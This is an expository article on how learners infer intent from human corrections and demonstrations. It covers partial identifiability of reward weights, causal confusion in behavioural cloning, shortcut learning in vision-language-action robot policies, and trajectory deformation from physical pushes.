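# Working out which feature a human correction was about

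## What a correction tells a learner, and what it leaves open

Reward learning studies how a machine can infer what a person wants from their behaviour, so that nobody has to write down the objective in advance. One kind of evidence is a correction, which is any human input that changes what a system did or proposed, such as a push on a robot arm, an edit to a draft, or a critique of an answer. A correction is good evidence that the person prefers the new behaviour to the old, but much weaker evidence of the reason. The learner needs the reason as soon as it meets a slightly different situation.

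A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, on a path that passes over a laptop, when a person takes hold of the arm and drags it clear. The same drag moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens the path and tilts the cup. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) start from almost exactly this case in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, and point out that a learner can fit the correction but explain it wrongly. A human onlooker would guess at once that the correction was about the laptop, because spilled coffee can damage it, but the robot has to start from a list of four things that changed.

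### Features, weights and imperfect people

A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour or of a scene, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop. The intended feature is the one the person meant to change. Most work on robot corrections assumes that the person scores behaviour by adding features up, each with its own weight. Write ξ for a trajectory (the sequence of positions the arm moves through) and Φᵢ(ξ) for the total of feature i along it. The reward is then

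R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ)

The numbers θ are the reward weights, which determine how much each feature counts and in which direction. In the basic version of the problem, the learner already has the features and must infer only the weights.

A linear reward is a simplification. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that it keeps the computation feasible and that the designer can put any nonlinearity into the features. Both arguments go back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Linear rewards are still in use. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply one to a simulated arm carrying coffee, with features for the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays.

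The learner observes the feature difference ΔΦ in a correction, which is the feature values of the corrected behaviour minus those of the original. A person with weights θ would see an improvement of θ·ΔΦ in the correction, which is the sum of the entries of ΔΦ, each multiplied by its weight.

People do not always pick what they like best, so the learner also needs a model of their mistakes. The usual one is the noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often:

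P(ξ | θ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ′))

The sum runs over every option ξ′ that the person could have chosen. The parameter β stands for reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. If there are only two options, leaving the robot alone or making the correction, the formula shrinks to

P(correction | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·ΔΦ))

The learner then applies Bayes' rule, giving more credence to weights that made the correction more probable. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) study robots that learn from pushes during a task. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, they add a penalty for the person's effort. In their approximation, the penalty is the same for all weights, so it drops out of the estimate and cannot help distinguish between explanations.

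### Two features that move together

Suppose every feature is scaled from 0 to 1, path length and tilt are ignored, and the drag raises the cup's distances from the laptop and the table edge by 0.3 each. A person who cares only about the laptop has weights (1, 0) and gains 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.3. A person who cares only about the edge has weights (0, 1) and also gains 0.3. Someone who cares equally about both has weights (0.5, 0.5) and gains 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. With β set to 5, all three would make this correction with probability 0.82. A person who wanted the cup nearer the laptop, with weights (−1, 0), would make it with probability only 0.18. The learner can therefore treat the drag as evidence against that last set of weights, but can't use it to distinguish among the first three.

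Whether further corrections help depends on the options open to the person. Imagine that the laptop sits right at the edge of the table, so that in every trajectory the person could have chosen, the distance to the edge equals the distance to the laptop plus some constant c. Substituting this into the reward gives

R(ξ) = (θ_laptop + θ_edge) Φ_laptop(ξ) + θ_edge c

The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels from the noisily rational formula and leaves only the sum of the two weights. A thousand more drags of the same kind would give a very precise estimate of that sum but no new information about how it is split between the two weights. Corrections from a more careful person would not help either, because the term cancels for every value of β.

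More weights fit the correction than the three examples suggest. Weights of (2, −1) also assign the drag a gain of 0.3, and they describe someone who wants the cup *near* the edge. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) caps the length of the weight vector at 1, which would exclude (2, −1) but keep every split from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The choice among those splits then depends on the learner's prior belief. A learner that initially favors neither feature and prefers small weights will settle on (0.5, 0.5), an even split that looks like a finding but comes from the prior.

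Two features rarely change in perfect lockstep, but when they come close, the learner needs much more evidence to tell which one the person cares about. Suppose each drag raises the laptop distance by 0.3 and the edge distance by 0.2, and the person cares only about the laptop. Under the two-option model with β = 5, the learner needs on average about 145 such choices before the odds favour (1, 0) over (0, 1) by twenty to one. If the drags left the edge distance unchanged, it would need about 14.

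In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that, in the data companies use to train language models, nobody can disentangle perfectly correlated factors, and separating strongly correlated ones takes a great deal of data. Small data sets can also contain accidental correlations. In the coffee scene of Merker and colleagues, an apple that is irrelevant to the task lies on the table. They warn that what a robot infers about such features from demonstrations reflects spurious correlations, not the person's intent.

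### What happens when the laptop moves

As long as the laptop stays at the edge, all three sets of weights rank the available paths in the same order, so the robot behaves well whichever set it has learned. The difference between them matters once somebody moves the laptop to the far side of the table. Three paths are then open to the arm, and the columns on the right give the reward of each under the three sets of weights.

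| Path | Laptop distance | Edge distance | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the near edge | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Along the far side | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Through the middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A robot with weights (1, 0) would choose the near edge, one with (0, 1) the far side, and one with (0.5, 0.5) the middle. If the person was worried about the laptop all along, the robot with weights (0, 1) now carries the coffee almost over it, even though those weights fit every past correction perfectly.

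The table edge in this example is a spurious correlate, a feature that varied with the intended one in the data but was not the reason for the correction. Moving the laptop creates a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets in use. Relying on the correlate instead of the cause is called causal confusion.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy reward models for text lose when the correlation between two qualities changes after training. They took pairs of language-model answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preference labels from a rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on the texts and labels, without the scores. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3% on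 new examples of the same kind and 64.5% on examples where the correlation was negative. At a training correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. Accuracy on the same kind of examples therefore fell by less than two points, while the gap between the two tests doubled from about five points to about ten. The correlation across the whole source data set is 0.63, high enough for this problem to arise in everyday data. Real annotators would also introduce disagreements that these formula-generated labels don't include.

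Ngui and colleagues placed a cup right beside a laptop. A robot arm was supposed to avoid the laptop but was free to approach the cup. The researchers trained several models on recorded motions that led the arm away from the laptop. All of the models learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, and none tied the feature to the laptop. The researchers produced the motions themselves and have not yet run a user study, but the failure does not depend on who moves the arm, because nothing in the motions distinguishes the laptop from the cup.

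This condition is generally called partial identifiability, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as several rewards being equally plausible given the feedback. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity remains for demonstrations, comparisons and other sources, assuming unlimited data. They found that this ambiguity is mostly harmless if the robot only has to act optimally in the environment where it learned. But they also proved that wherever a new environment's dynamics differ, the data may leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained. That theorem relies on rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to, and it concerns changed dynamics rather than moved furniture, so the laptop case is only analogous.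 Their suggestion to reduce the ambiguity by combining data from more than one environment still applies.

### Slips of the hand and missing features

Besides correlation in the scene, a correction can mislead because people are clumsy, especially with a seven-jointed arm. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wants the robot to carry coffee closer to the table and doesn't care how near it comes to their body. The simulated pushes varied randomly around the ideal one, with a bias towards the person, as if the person tended to pull the arm in while pressing it down. A learner that treated every change as intended first concluded that the distance to the person mattered, and the person then had to work to correct this. With an ideal simulated person, the same learner found the right weights.

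Random slips raise a feature about as often as they lower it, so they should average out over many corrections. A biased slip always goes the same way, so it behaves like one more correlated feature, and repeating it only reinforces its effect.

The third possibility is that the intended feature is missing from the learner's hypothesis space, the set of objectives it can represent. In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a person wants cups kept close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. Bayes' rule will still rank the objectives the robot does have, but the highest-ranked one is only the least bad of them. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the input. The risk grows as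 the hypothesis space becomes richer, because some combination of known features will then come close to explaining almost any single push.

A single push can look the same whichever of these problems a learner faces, but the remedies have little in common. If features change together, the learner needs situations in which they change separately. More corrections will compensate for random slips, and a missing feature has to be added.

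### How other kinds of feedback compare

How much feedback leaves open depends largely on the options the person was choosing among. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) turned this into a general method of listing the person's options, stating which robot behaviour each one corresponds to, and applying the noisily rational model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses this method to describe six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations.

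In a demonstration, the person guides the robot through the whole task, choosing from all the trajectories they could have shown. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) defines a physical correction as a change to only a snippet of what the robot was already doing. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world that contains a rug and a goal. A demonstration that goes around the rug shows that the rug is bad and the goal is good. A correction shows much the same about the rug but nothing about the goal, because every available correction ends at the goal.

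A correction also needs more interpretation than a demonstration. The person moves the arm at one moment, and the learner must assume what the rest of the path should have been, typically by bending the old path smoothly while keeping its ends fixed. Part of the difference in features between the old and new paths therefore comes from that assumption rather than from the person's correction.

Comparisons are easier for the person, who only picks the better of two behaviours. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note, but the robot can choose two paths that differ in the feature it is unsure about. They recommend starting with demonstrations, which are rich but noisy, and refining with comparisons. However, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when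 people act very suboptimally, and that overestimating β can badly damage what the robot learns. The sensible value of β probably differs between a push and a mouse click, so a learner that uses one default for both will give one of them too much weight.

An edit to a draft, like a physical correction, gives the learner a before and an after, and usually changes several things at once. The learner can imitate the edited text, or treat the pair as a comparison in which the edited version was preferred. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several such interpretations. Under any of them, the edit itself may still be unreliable. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which examines clinicians' edits to drafts by language models, warns against assuming that every edit is good enough to use as ground truth.

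A verbal critique can show which feature matters more directly than a physical correction can, because the person chooses which aspect to talk about. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık gives the example of someone who asks for larger slices of a dessert and does not mention the syrup, and observes that the choice of topic is itself evidence about what the person cares about. "Keep away from the laptop" would have identified the relevant feature at once, which a thousand drags along the table edge could not do. The robot would still have to work out how far away is far enough and how long a detour the person would accept.

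## Causal confusion in imitation learning

A learner can also copy what people do without learning a reward. Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the learner fits a function from the recorded observations to the actions the expert took. This method uses no reward weights, but the learner still has to work out which parts of the observation the expert was responding to, and it can go wrong in the same way as a robot that mistakes the table edge for the laptop.

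The best-known example of this mistake is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives images of the road and the dashboard, while model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models fit the recordings well, but only model B drives well on the road, even though model A has more information. Model A has learned to brake only when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause. The researchers supported the thought experiment with experiments in simulation.

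### Why held-out recordings hide the fault

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes for two seconds out of every twenty. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then 99% accurate, because it is wrong on only two of every 200 frames. These are the frame where braking starts and the light is still off, and the frame where braking ends and the light is still on. A rule based on pedestrians that misreads 2% of frames would be only 98% accurate. Testing on recordings held back from training, the usual safeguard, would also favour the brake-light rule, because the human driver is still operating the light in those recordings.

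When the network drives, its own braking controls the light. It starts with the brake off, so the light stays off and the network doesn't brake for the pedestrian. If something did set the brake, the light would stay on and the car would never move again. The rule was right 99% of the time because it repeated the driver's previous action, and the two frames it got wrong were the only ones in which the driver changed what they were doing.

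The problem extends beyond brake lights. Let X denote the current observation, A the expert's current action, and Z the previous observation and action together. Z affects nearly everything in X, including the car's speed and position. Z also predicts A, since people mostly keep doing what they were just doing. Many parts of X therefore correlate with A without causing it. According to De Haan and colleagues, the learner needs p(A | do(X)), the probability of each expert action if somebody set the observation by hand. Recordings supply only p(A | X), the probability of each action given what the expert happened to see. The two probabilities differ for the brake light because switching it on by hand would not make a driver brake.

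A standard statistical test on the recordings can fail to pick out the true causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues showed this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They added the car's previous action to its two real state variables. The real variables carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's next action, and the previous action carried 0.654, more than the first real variable. The standard test measures how much each variable still reveals about the next action once the past is known. On that measure, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, because in this task the past fully determines the present state. The test would therefore have rejected the real causes along with the previous action, which was only a spurious correlate.

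The researchers then measured how much causal confusion hurt performance on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, a one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the policy also saw the previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not people. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The ordinary policies' scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations increased, while the confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the ordinary one but still played worse.

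De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had published in 2019 on driving in a near-photorealistic video game. Both of Wang's policies took an overhead view as input, and one also took the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
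| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted held-out driving better but drove much worse. Wang and colleagues had not set out to test for causal confusion, and the spreads for interventions and collisions overlap. The table is therefore suggestive evidence for the brake-light explanation, but it doesn't rule out other ways history could make driving worse.

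### Searching over subsets of inputs

The 2019 remedy treats the problem as a search. If the observation has n inputs and each either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible answers. De Haan and colleagues write each answer as a list G of ones and zeros, with a one for every input the policy may use. They then train a single network to act under all of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

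The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, which sets the inputs that G excludes to zero. The network also receives G, so that it can distinguish an excluded input from one whose value is actually zero. Each training step draws a new G at random and adjusts the network to match the expert's recorded actions. The trained network provides a policy for every subset of inputs, including one that ignores the brake light.

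The learner now has to find out which of these policies is right, and the recordings can't settle that. One way is to ask the expert:

1. Run policies for randomly chosen subsets and collect the situations they get into.
2. Keep the situations in which the policies disagree most about what to do.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in those situations.
4. Draw a subset, measure how far its policy departs from the expert's answers, and update a weight for each input according to whether including it tends to reduce the error. Repeat, drawing subsets with highly weighted inputs more often.
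5. Return the most probable subset.

The other way needs no expert. The learner draws a subset, lets its policy attempt the whole task, and updates the weights from the total reward. In both versions, the probability of a subset is proportional to exp(w·G), where w holds one weight per input. The weights come from a linear regression, so the learner estimates n numbers instead of scoring 2ⁿ subsets, which would be more than a billion for 30 inputs. This method assumes that each input adds to the score independently, which could mislead the search if two inputs were useful only in combination.

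On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the true causes and brought performance close to the unconfounded level within tens of episodes. Expert queries also found the right inputs on both tasks. DAgger, an older method, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in the situations it reaches, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. It needed hundreds of queries to get similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Some of the advantage over DAgger comes from the set-up, because the researchers had planted one spurious input among a handful of real ones. They only needed queries to determine which inputs to drop, whereas DAgger uses its queries to teach the policy what to do.

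Expert queries failed on the Atari games, but trial runs worked, and on Pong and UpNDown they recovered all the performance lost to the planted symbol. De Haan and colleagues suspect that expert queries failed because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring points. These results are the opposite of what a robot that learns from corrections needs. A person can usually say what they would have done, but a trial run is informative only if something can score it, and the score is what the robot is trying to learn.

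The method also depends on disentangled inputs, where each input describes one thing. Pixels don't satisfy this, so for Atari the researchers first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that varied as independently as possible. To test how much this mattered, they used a random rotation to mix the confounded MountainCar inputs together. The reward fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after expert queries. Blanking one mixed input removes part of the cause along with part of the correlate, so no subset of the inputs keeps the whole cause and drops the correlate.

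### The covariate-shift objection

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that cloned policies rely too heavily on their own past actions but deny that causal inference is needed to explain why. They attribute the problem to ordinary covariate shift, in which the situations the learner faces differ from those in training but the right action in each stays the same. Feedback makes the shift severe because each action changes what the learner sees next, so one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where further mistakes are likely.

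Two variables are confounded if setting one by hand would give a different result from observing it. Spencer and colleagues found no true confounders in the 2019 experiments, where the policy could observe everything relevant. They argue that with unlimited data covering every situation, and a model flexible enough to represent the expert, plain behavioural cloning would recover the expert's policy.

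In the invented driving data, one frame in 200 shows a pedestrian ahead with the brake light still off, and the driver always brakes in these frames. A learner with enough of them would discover that the driver is responding to the pedestrian rather than the light. A learner with few of them, or with a network too limited to fit everything, loses very little accuracy by getting them wrong.

If a policy errs in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. A learner that gets the expert's advice in the situations it reaches itself can keep this excess to about Tε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the first bound amounts to a wrong action at every step, and the second to about one wrong action in total.

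The remedy then depends on how hard the problem is. If the model can represent the expert's policy, Spencer and colleagues recommend simply collecting more data. If it can't, and the expert never visits some of the situations the learner will reach, somebody has to query the expert, as DAgger does. In between lies what they call the Goldilocks regime, where the model is imperfect but the expert visits every relevant situation at least occasionally. For this they propose ALICE, a family of methods that run the learner in a simulator to see where it goes. The simplest version multiplies the training loss for each recorded situation s by

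(how often the learner visits s) / (how often the expert visits s)

The car that never brakes would spend many frames with a pedestrian in view and its brake light off. ALICE would therefore heavily weight the few frames in which the human driver was in the same situation, and the brake-light rule would no longer look accurate.

Spencer and colleagues also questioned the earlier benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks. On Hopper, for example, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They report that cloning also gave reasonable results, with stronger optimisation and different models, in experiments where others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found it weak. Poor training may therefore account for part of the 2019 gap. However, because cloning did so well, ALICE had nothing to improve on these tasks, and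 the case for it rests on theory.

If the problem is the wrong choice of cause, masking the brake light should fix the driver, and more recordings of the same kind should do little. If the problem is covariate shift, broader recordings should help even with the light in view, and so should giving extra weight to the situations the learner reaches. The results of de Haan and colleagues give some support to each account, since some confounded policies caught up when given more demonstrations and others never did. Their side result with GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the expert's, fits the covariate-shift account better. On Hopper, adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to GAIL's performance, though GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes. GAIL doesn't search for causes, but it does train on situations that the policy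 itself gets into.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the data contain any cases that separate the two features. More data or better weighting can help distinguish the features if there are a few such cases, but the amount of data is irrelevant if there are none, as with the laptop fixed at the table edge.

Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning would fail even with unlimited data if there were a hidden cause. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) work out this case in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. They distinguish things the expert knows but the learner doesn't from noise that neither can see. Their example is airline pricing, where staff know about seasonal events that the data omit, while fluctuating operating costs change the final price without the staff knowing. Because such noise persists for a while, recent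 prices predict the current one for reasons unrelated to the staff's decisions. Shao and colleagues therefore rely on history from more than k steps ago, when the noise was too old to affect the present. They look for a policy whose errors are zero on average given that older history. This requires a reasonable guess at k, and noise that is added to the action.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the brake-light example in these terms, with the hazard on the road as the hidden variable that makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. The example then supports either de Haan or Spencer, depending on whether the hazard is visible in the camera image.

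Researchers have not settled on one diagnosis. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, leans towards Spencer's view and advises looking for the cause in data coverage, history length, training choices and distribution shift. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a persistent risk, whichever name is used. It lists fixes for several versions of the problem and notes that none has been shown to work on another version. It also describes a policy component that can solve its imitation problem exactly by copying its input, and more data can't remove that shortcut.

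### The colour behind the bookshelf

Spurious correlates can come from the scene as well as from the robot's own past actions. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to take a particular book off a shelf. The arm was supposed to pull the book out horizontally if it stood alone, and vertically if another book lay on top, so that the upper book didn't fall. The researchers arranged the 120 demonstrations so that background colour partly predicted the motion.

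| Book on top? | Background | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Yes | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Yes | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

In testing, the background was always white, and the policy succeeded in only 44% of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, which made that book fall to the floor.

A rule based on the stacked book, the intended feature, fits all 120 demonstrations, while a rule based on background colour fits only 100. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a model may rely on a shortcut because it is easier to learn than the true cause, even if the cause predicts the right action more reliably. A hidden confounder can't explain the result, because the intended feature was always visible. Feedback can't explain it either, because the arm's actions don't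 change the wall's colour. Covariate shift in the broad sense remains a possible explanation, since the tests contained only white backgrounds.

CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, repairs the data without identifying the feature at fault. It runs the trained policy repeatedly and marks each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For each demonstration, it then estimates how much giving it slightly more weight in training would have raised the probability of the actions in each run. The demonstration's score is this influence multiplied by the run's mark, averaged over all runs. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed runs more likely score badly, and CUPID drops them. On the bookshelf task, it singled out horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Retraining on the remaining data raised success from 11 of 25 trials to 21 of 25 (84%).

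A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trained a classifier to tell failed runs from successful ones. The classifier seems to have treated the stacked book as the cause of failure, since the failures had it in common. A record of failures can therefore be as ambiguous as a record of demonstrations. Filtering out demonstrations with the stacked book would remove the ones the robot most needed.

### Shortcuts in generalist robot policies

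Generalist robot policies learn many tasks from large pooled datasets. Most are now vision-language-action models, which start from a model pretrained on images and text and learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that more data and an explicit instruction did not remove the ambiguity. When they asked three such policies, in simulation, to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the training data.

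The policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes that many laboratories recorded separately. Xing and colleagues blame the dataset's structure. Each sub-dataset has little variety and barely overlaps with the others, so a scene's appearance reveals which laboratory recorded it and therefore which tasks are likely.

They make this precise for two equally large sub-datasets with nothing in common. Let u stand for what matters to the task, such as the object's position, and v for what doesn't, such as the camera viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset the two are independent. Across the pooled data they share exactly one bit of information, namely which sub-dataset an episode belongs to. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the dependence between them is

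I(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of u and v within both sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one object position in each, C is 0 and the dependence is complete. With five equally common viewpoints and five positions in each, C is about 9.3 and the dependence falls to 0.30. Overlap between the sub-datasets lowers the ceiling further, to zero if they overlap completely.

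Xing and colleagues tested the idea with counterfactual pairings. They trained policies on two sub-datasets, each with its own set of object positions and its own range of camera viewpoints, and then swapped the viewpoints. A policy that has learned the task should still succeed, while one that relies on the viewpoint will carry out the wrong task. More variety within the sub-datasets, or less distance between them, generally reduced the shortcuts. However, variety only helps if it breaks the link between the viewpoint and the task. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving every task its own, one model's success on the swapped pairs dropped to zero.

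The team repeated the test on a real robot arm with π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. After fine-tuning on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, the model succeeded in 20% of the cases with swapped viewpoints. Its shortcut score, based on people's judgments of how far it followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction, was 0.6. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success to 55% and cut the shortcut score to 0.15. Although the third object had no direct bearing on the original tasks, it seems to have helped by giving the model cases in which the viewpoint changed but the right action didn't. These experiments were small and used a correlation that the team had planted, and Xing and colleagues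 acknowledge that they have not identified which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection.

### Changing the training instead of the data

Two models can learn different things from identical data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues ran the swapped-viewpoint test on several vision-language-action models in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026). The small SmolVLA never took the shortcut, while π0 took it almost every time. Replacing the pretrained model inside SmolVLA was enough to change its behaviour, and the replacement with the best general benchmark scores was among those prone to shortcuts. The researchers blocked the flow of information at different layers and found that the image pulls the planned action towards the shortcut early on. The instruction pulls it back later in some models but hardly does so in others.

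The remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features alone. The classifier is trained to predict accurately, while the visual part of the policy is trained to make those predictions worse. The image features that reveal the task therefore keep changing during training, so the instruction becomes a more stable signal of the task. The table shows percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

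| Model | Success, swapped pairs | Shortcut taken, swapped pairs | Success, original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

SmolVLA's first row shows that a model can avoid the shortcut and still fail the task, since it mostly failed on swapped pairs in some other way. With π0.5, a successor to π0, scrubbing worked in two training runs, but in the third the model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. On a real robot, where the cup's colour and the background each revealed the task, a SmolVLA variant went from 0% to 100% success on swapped pairs, though with only one training run per condition.

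After scrubbing, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the models' image features, so the policy still represented the misleading cue but had stopped relying on it. The 2019 remedy, by contrast, blanked the offending input altogether. Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength for each model partly by its success on swapped pairs, which is a weakness because someone who didn't know which correlation to break could not tune it that way. They describe tuning without such tests as an open problem.

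Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) return to disentangled inputs in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They alter the viewpoint, background or image quality in clips of robot motion. One encoder learns to give the same output for differently altered versions of a clip, so it captures the task. Another learns to give the same output for different clips altered in the same way, so it captures the appearance. The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next few moments and to keep its summary of the present scene separate from appearance.

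In simulation with swapped viewpoints, the baseline never completed the instructed task and had a shortcut score of 0.73. The full method succeeded 58% of the time and had a score of 0.05. A version that predicted the future with an ordinary encoder, which mixes task and appearance, also never succeeded and had a score of 0.65. On a real robot, success on swapped pairs rose from 29.7% to 80.2%, and the shortcut disappeared. A version that matched the task encoder's output for the present moment did about as well, at 83.3%, which suggests that separating task from appearance mattered more for this test than predicting the future.

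Kim and colleagues had to decide in advance which kinds of change the policy should ignore. They note that a background may be irrelevant in one setting and part of the task in another, so a policy that always ignores it could lose information it needs. Their method also does not address other correlates, such as the layout of objects or the habits of a particular demonstrator. In the coffee scene, a designer could safely tell the robot to ignore the lighting, but not the table edge, because some people want their cup kept away from it.

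## Choosing one feature to update from a physical push

When someone pushes a robot arm, the robot can compare what it was about to do, feature by feature, with a rough indication of what the person wanted instead. A robot that learns only from recordings can't do this because it has no plan of its own to compare them with. Most robots that could make this comparison don't. Arms that work near people usually use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring held it to its planned path. A person can push the arm aside, but it returns to the same path when they let go. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the robot should treat the force as evidence about its objective and change how it does the rest of the task.

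An earlier method adjusted the weight of every feature that a push changed. A 2018 follow-up adjusted only one weight per push because, according to its abstract, real users don't isolate exactly what they want to change. The Center for Human-Compatible AI reprinted the abstract in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). The journal article by Losey and colleagues derives and compares both rules.

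### From a force to an intended trajectory

Because the robot measures the force at a single moment, it has to guess the rest of the path that the person had in mind. Losey and colleagues compute this intended trajectory as

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned path and ξ_h is the intended one. U_h lists the human force at every time step, with the measured push at the present step and zero at all others. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A determines how the bend spreads.

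A common choice of A penalises changes in velocity. It has 2 on the diagonal, −1 next to the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If a path has seven points with both ends fixed, and a push moves the middle point by 6 cm, the points on either side of it move by 4 cm and the next ones by 2 cm. If A were the identity matrix, only the middle point would move, and the arm would have to jerk out by 6 cm and straight back.

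The idea of bending the path comes from Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They looked for the bend that best follows the person's force, assuming the force will stay the same for a while. They penalized jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) because human reaching movements have little of it. They also required the new path to match the old one in position and velocity at both ends of the bend, so that the person wouldn't feel a sudden jump in force. The solution is a fixed shape multiplied by the force, so the robot can compute the shape in advance.

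Losey and colleagues compared two ways a robot could respond to a person's pushes, using a simulation in which it carried coffee over a laptop. One robot bent its path without learning why the person had pushed it. This changed the path only near each push, so the simulated person had to keep correcting it. The other robot learned from the pushes and avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections.

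The choice of A also affects which features appear to have changed. In simulated scenes with randomly placed objects, *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) found that spreading a correction widely worked well when there were few objects. In cluttered scenes, a wide bend was more likely to change the path's distance to objects unrelated to the correction, and the robot then updated the wrong weights.

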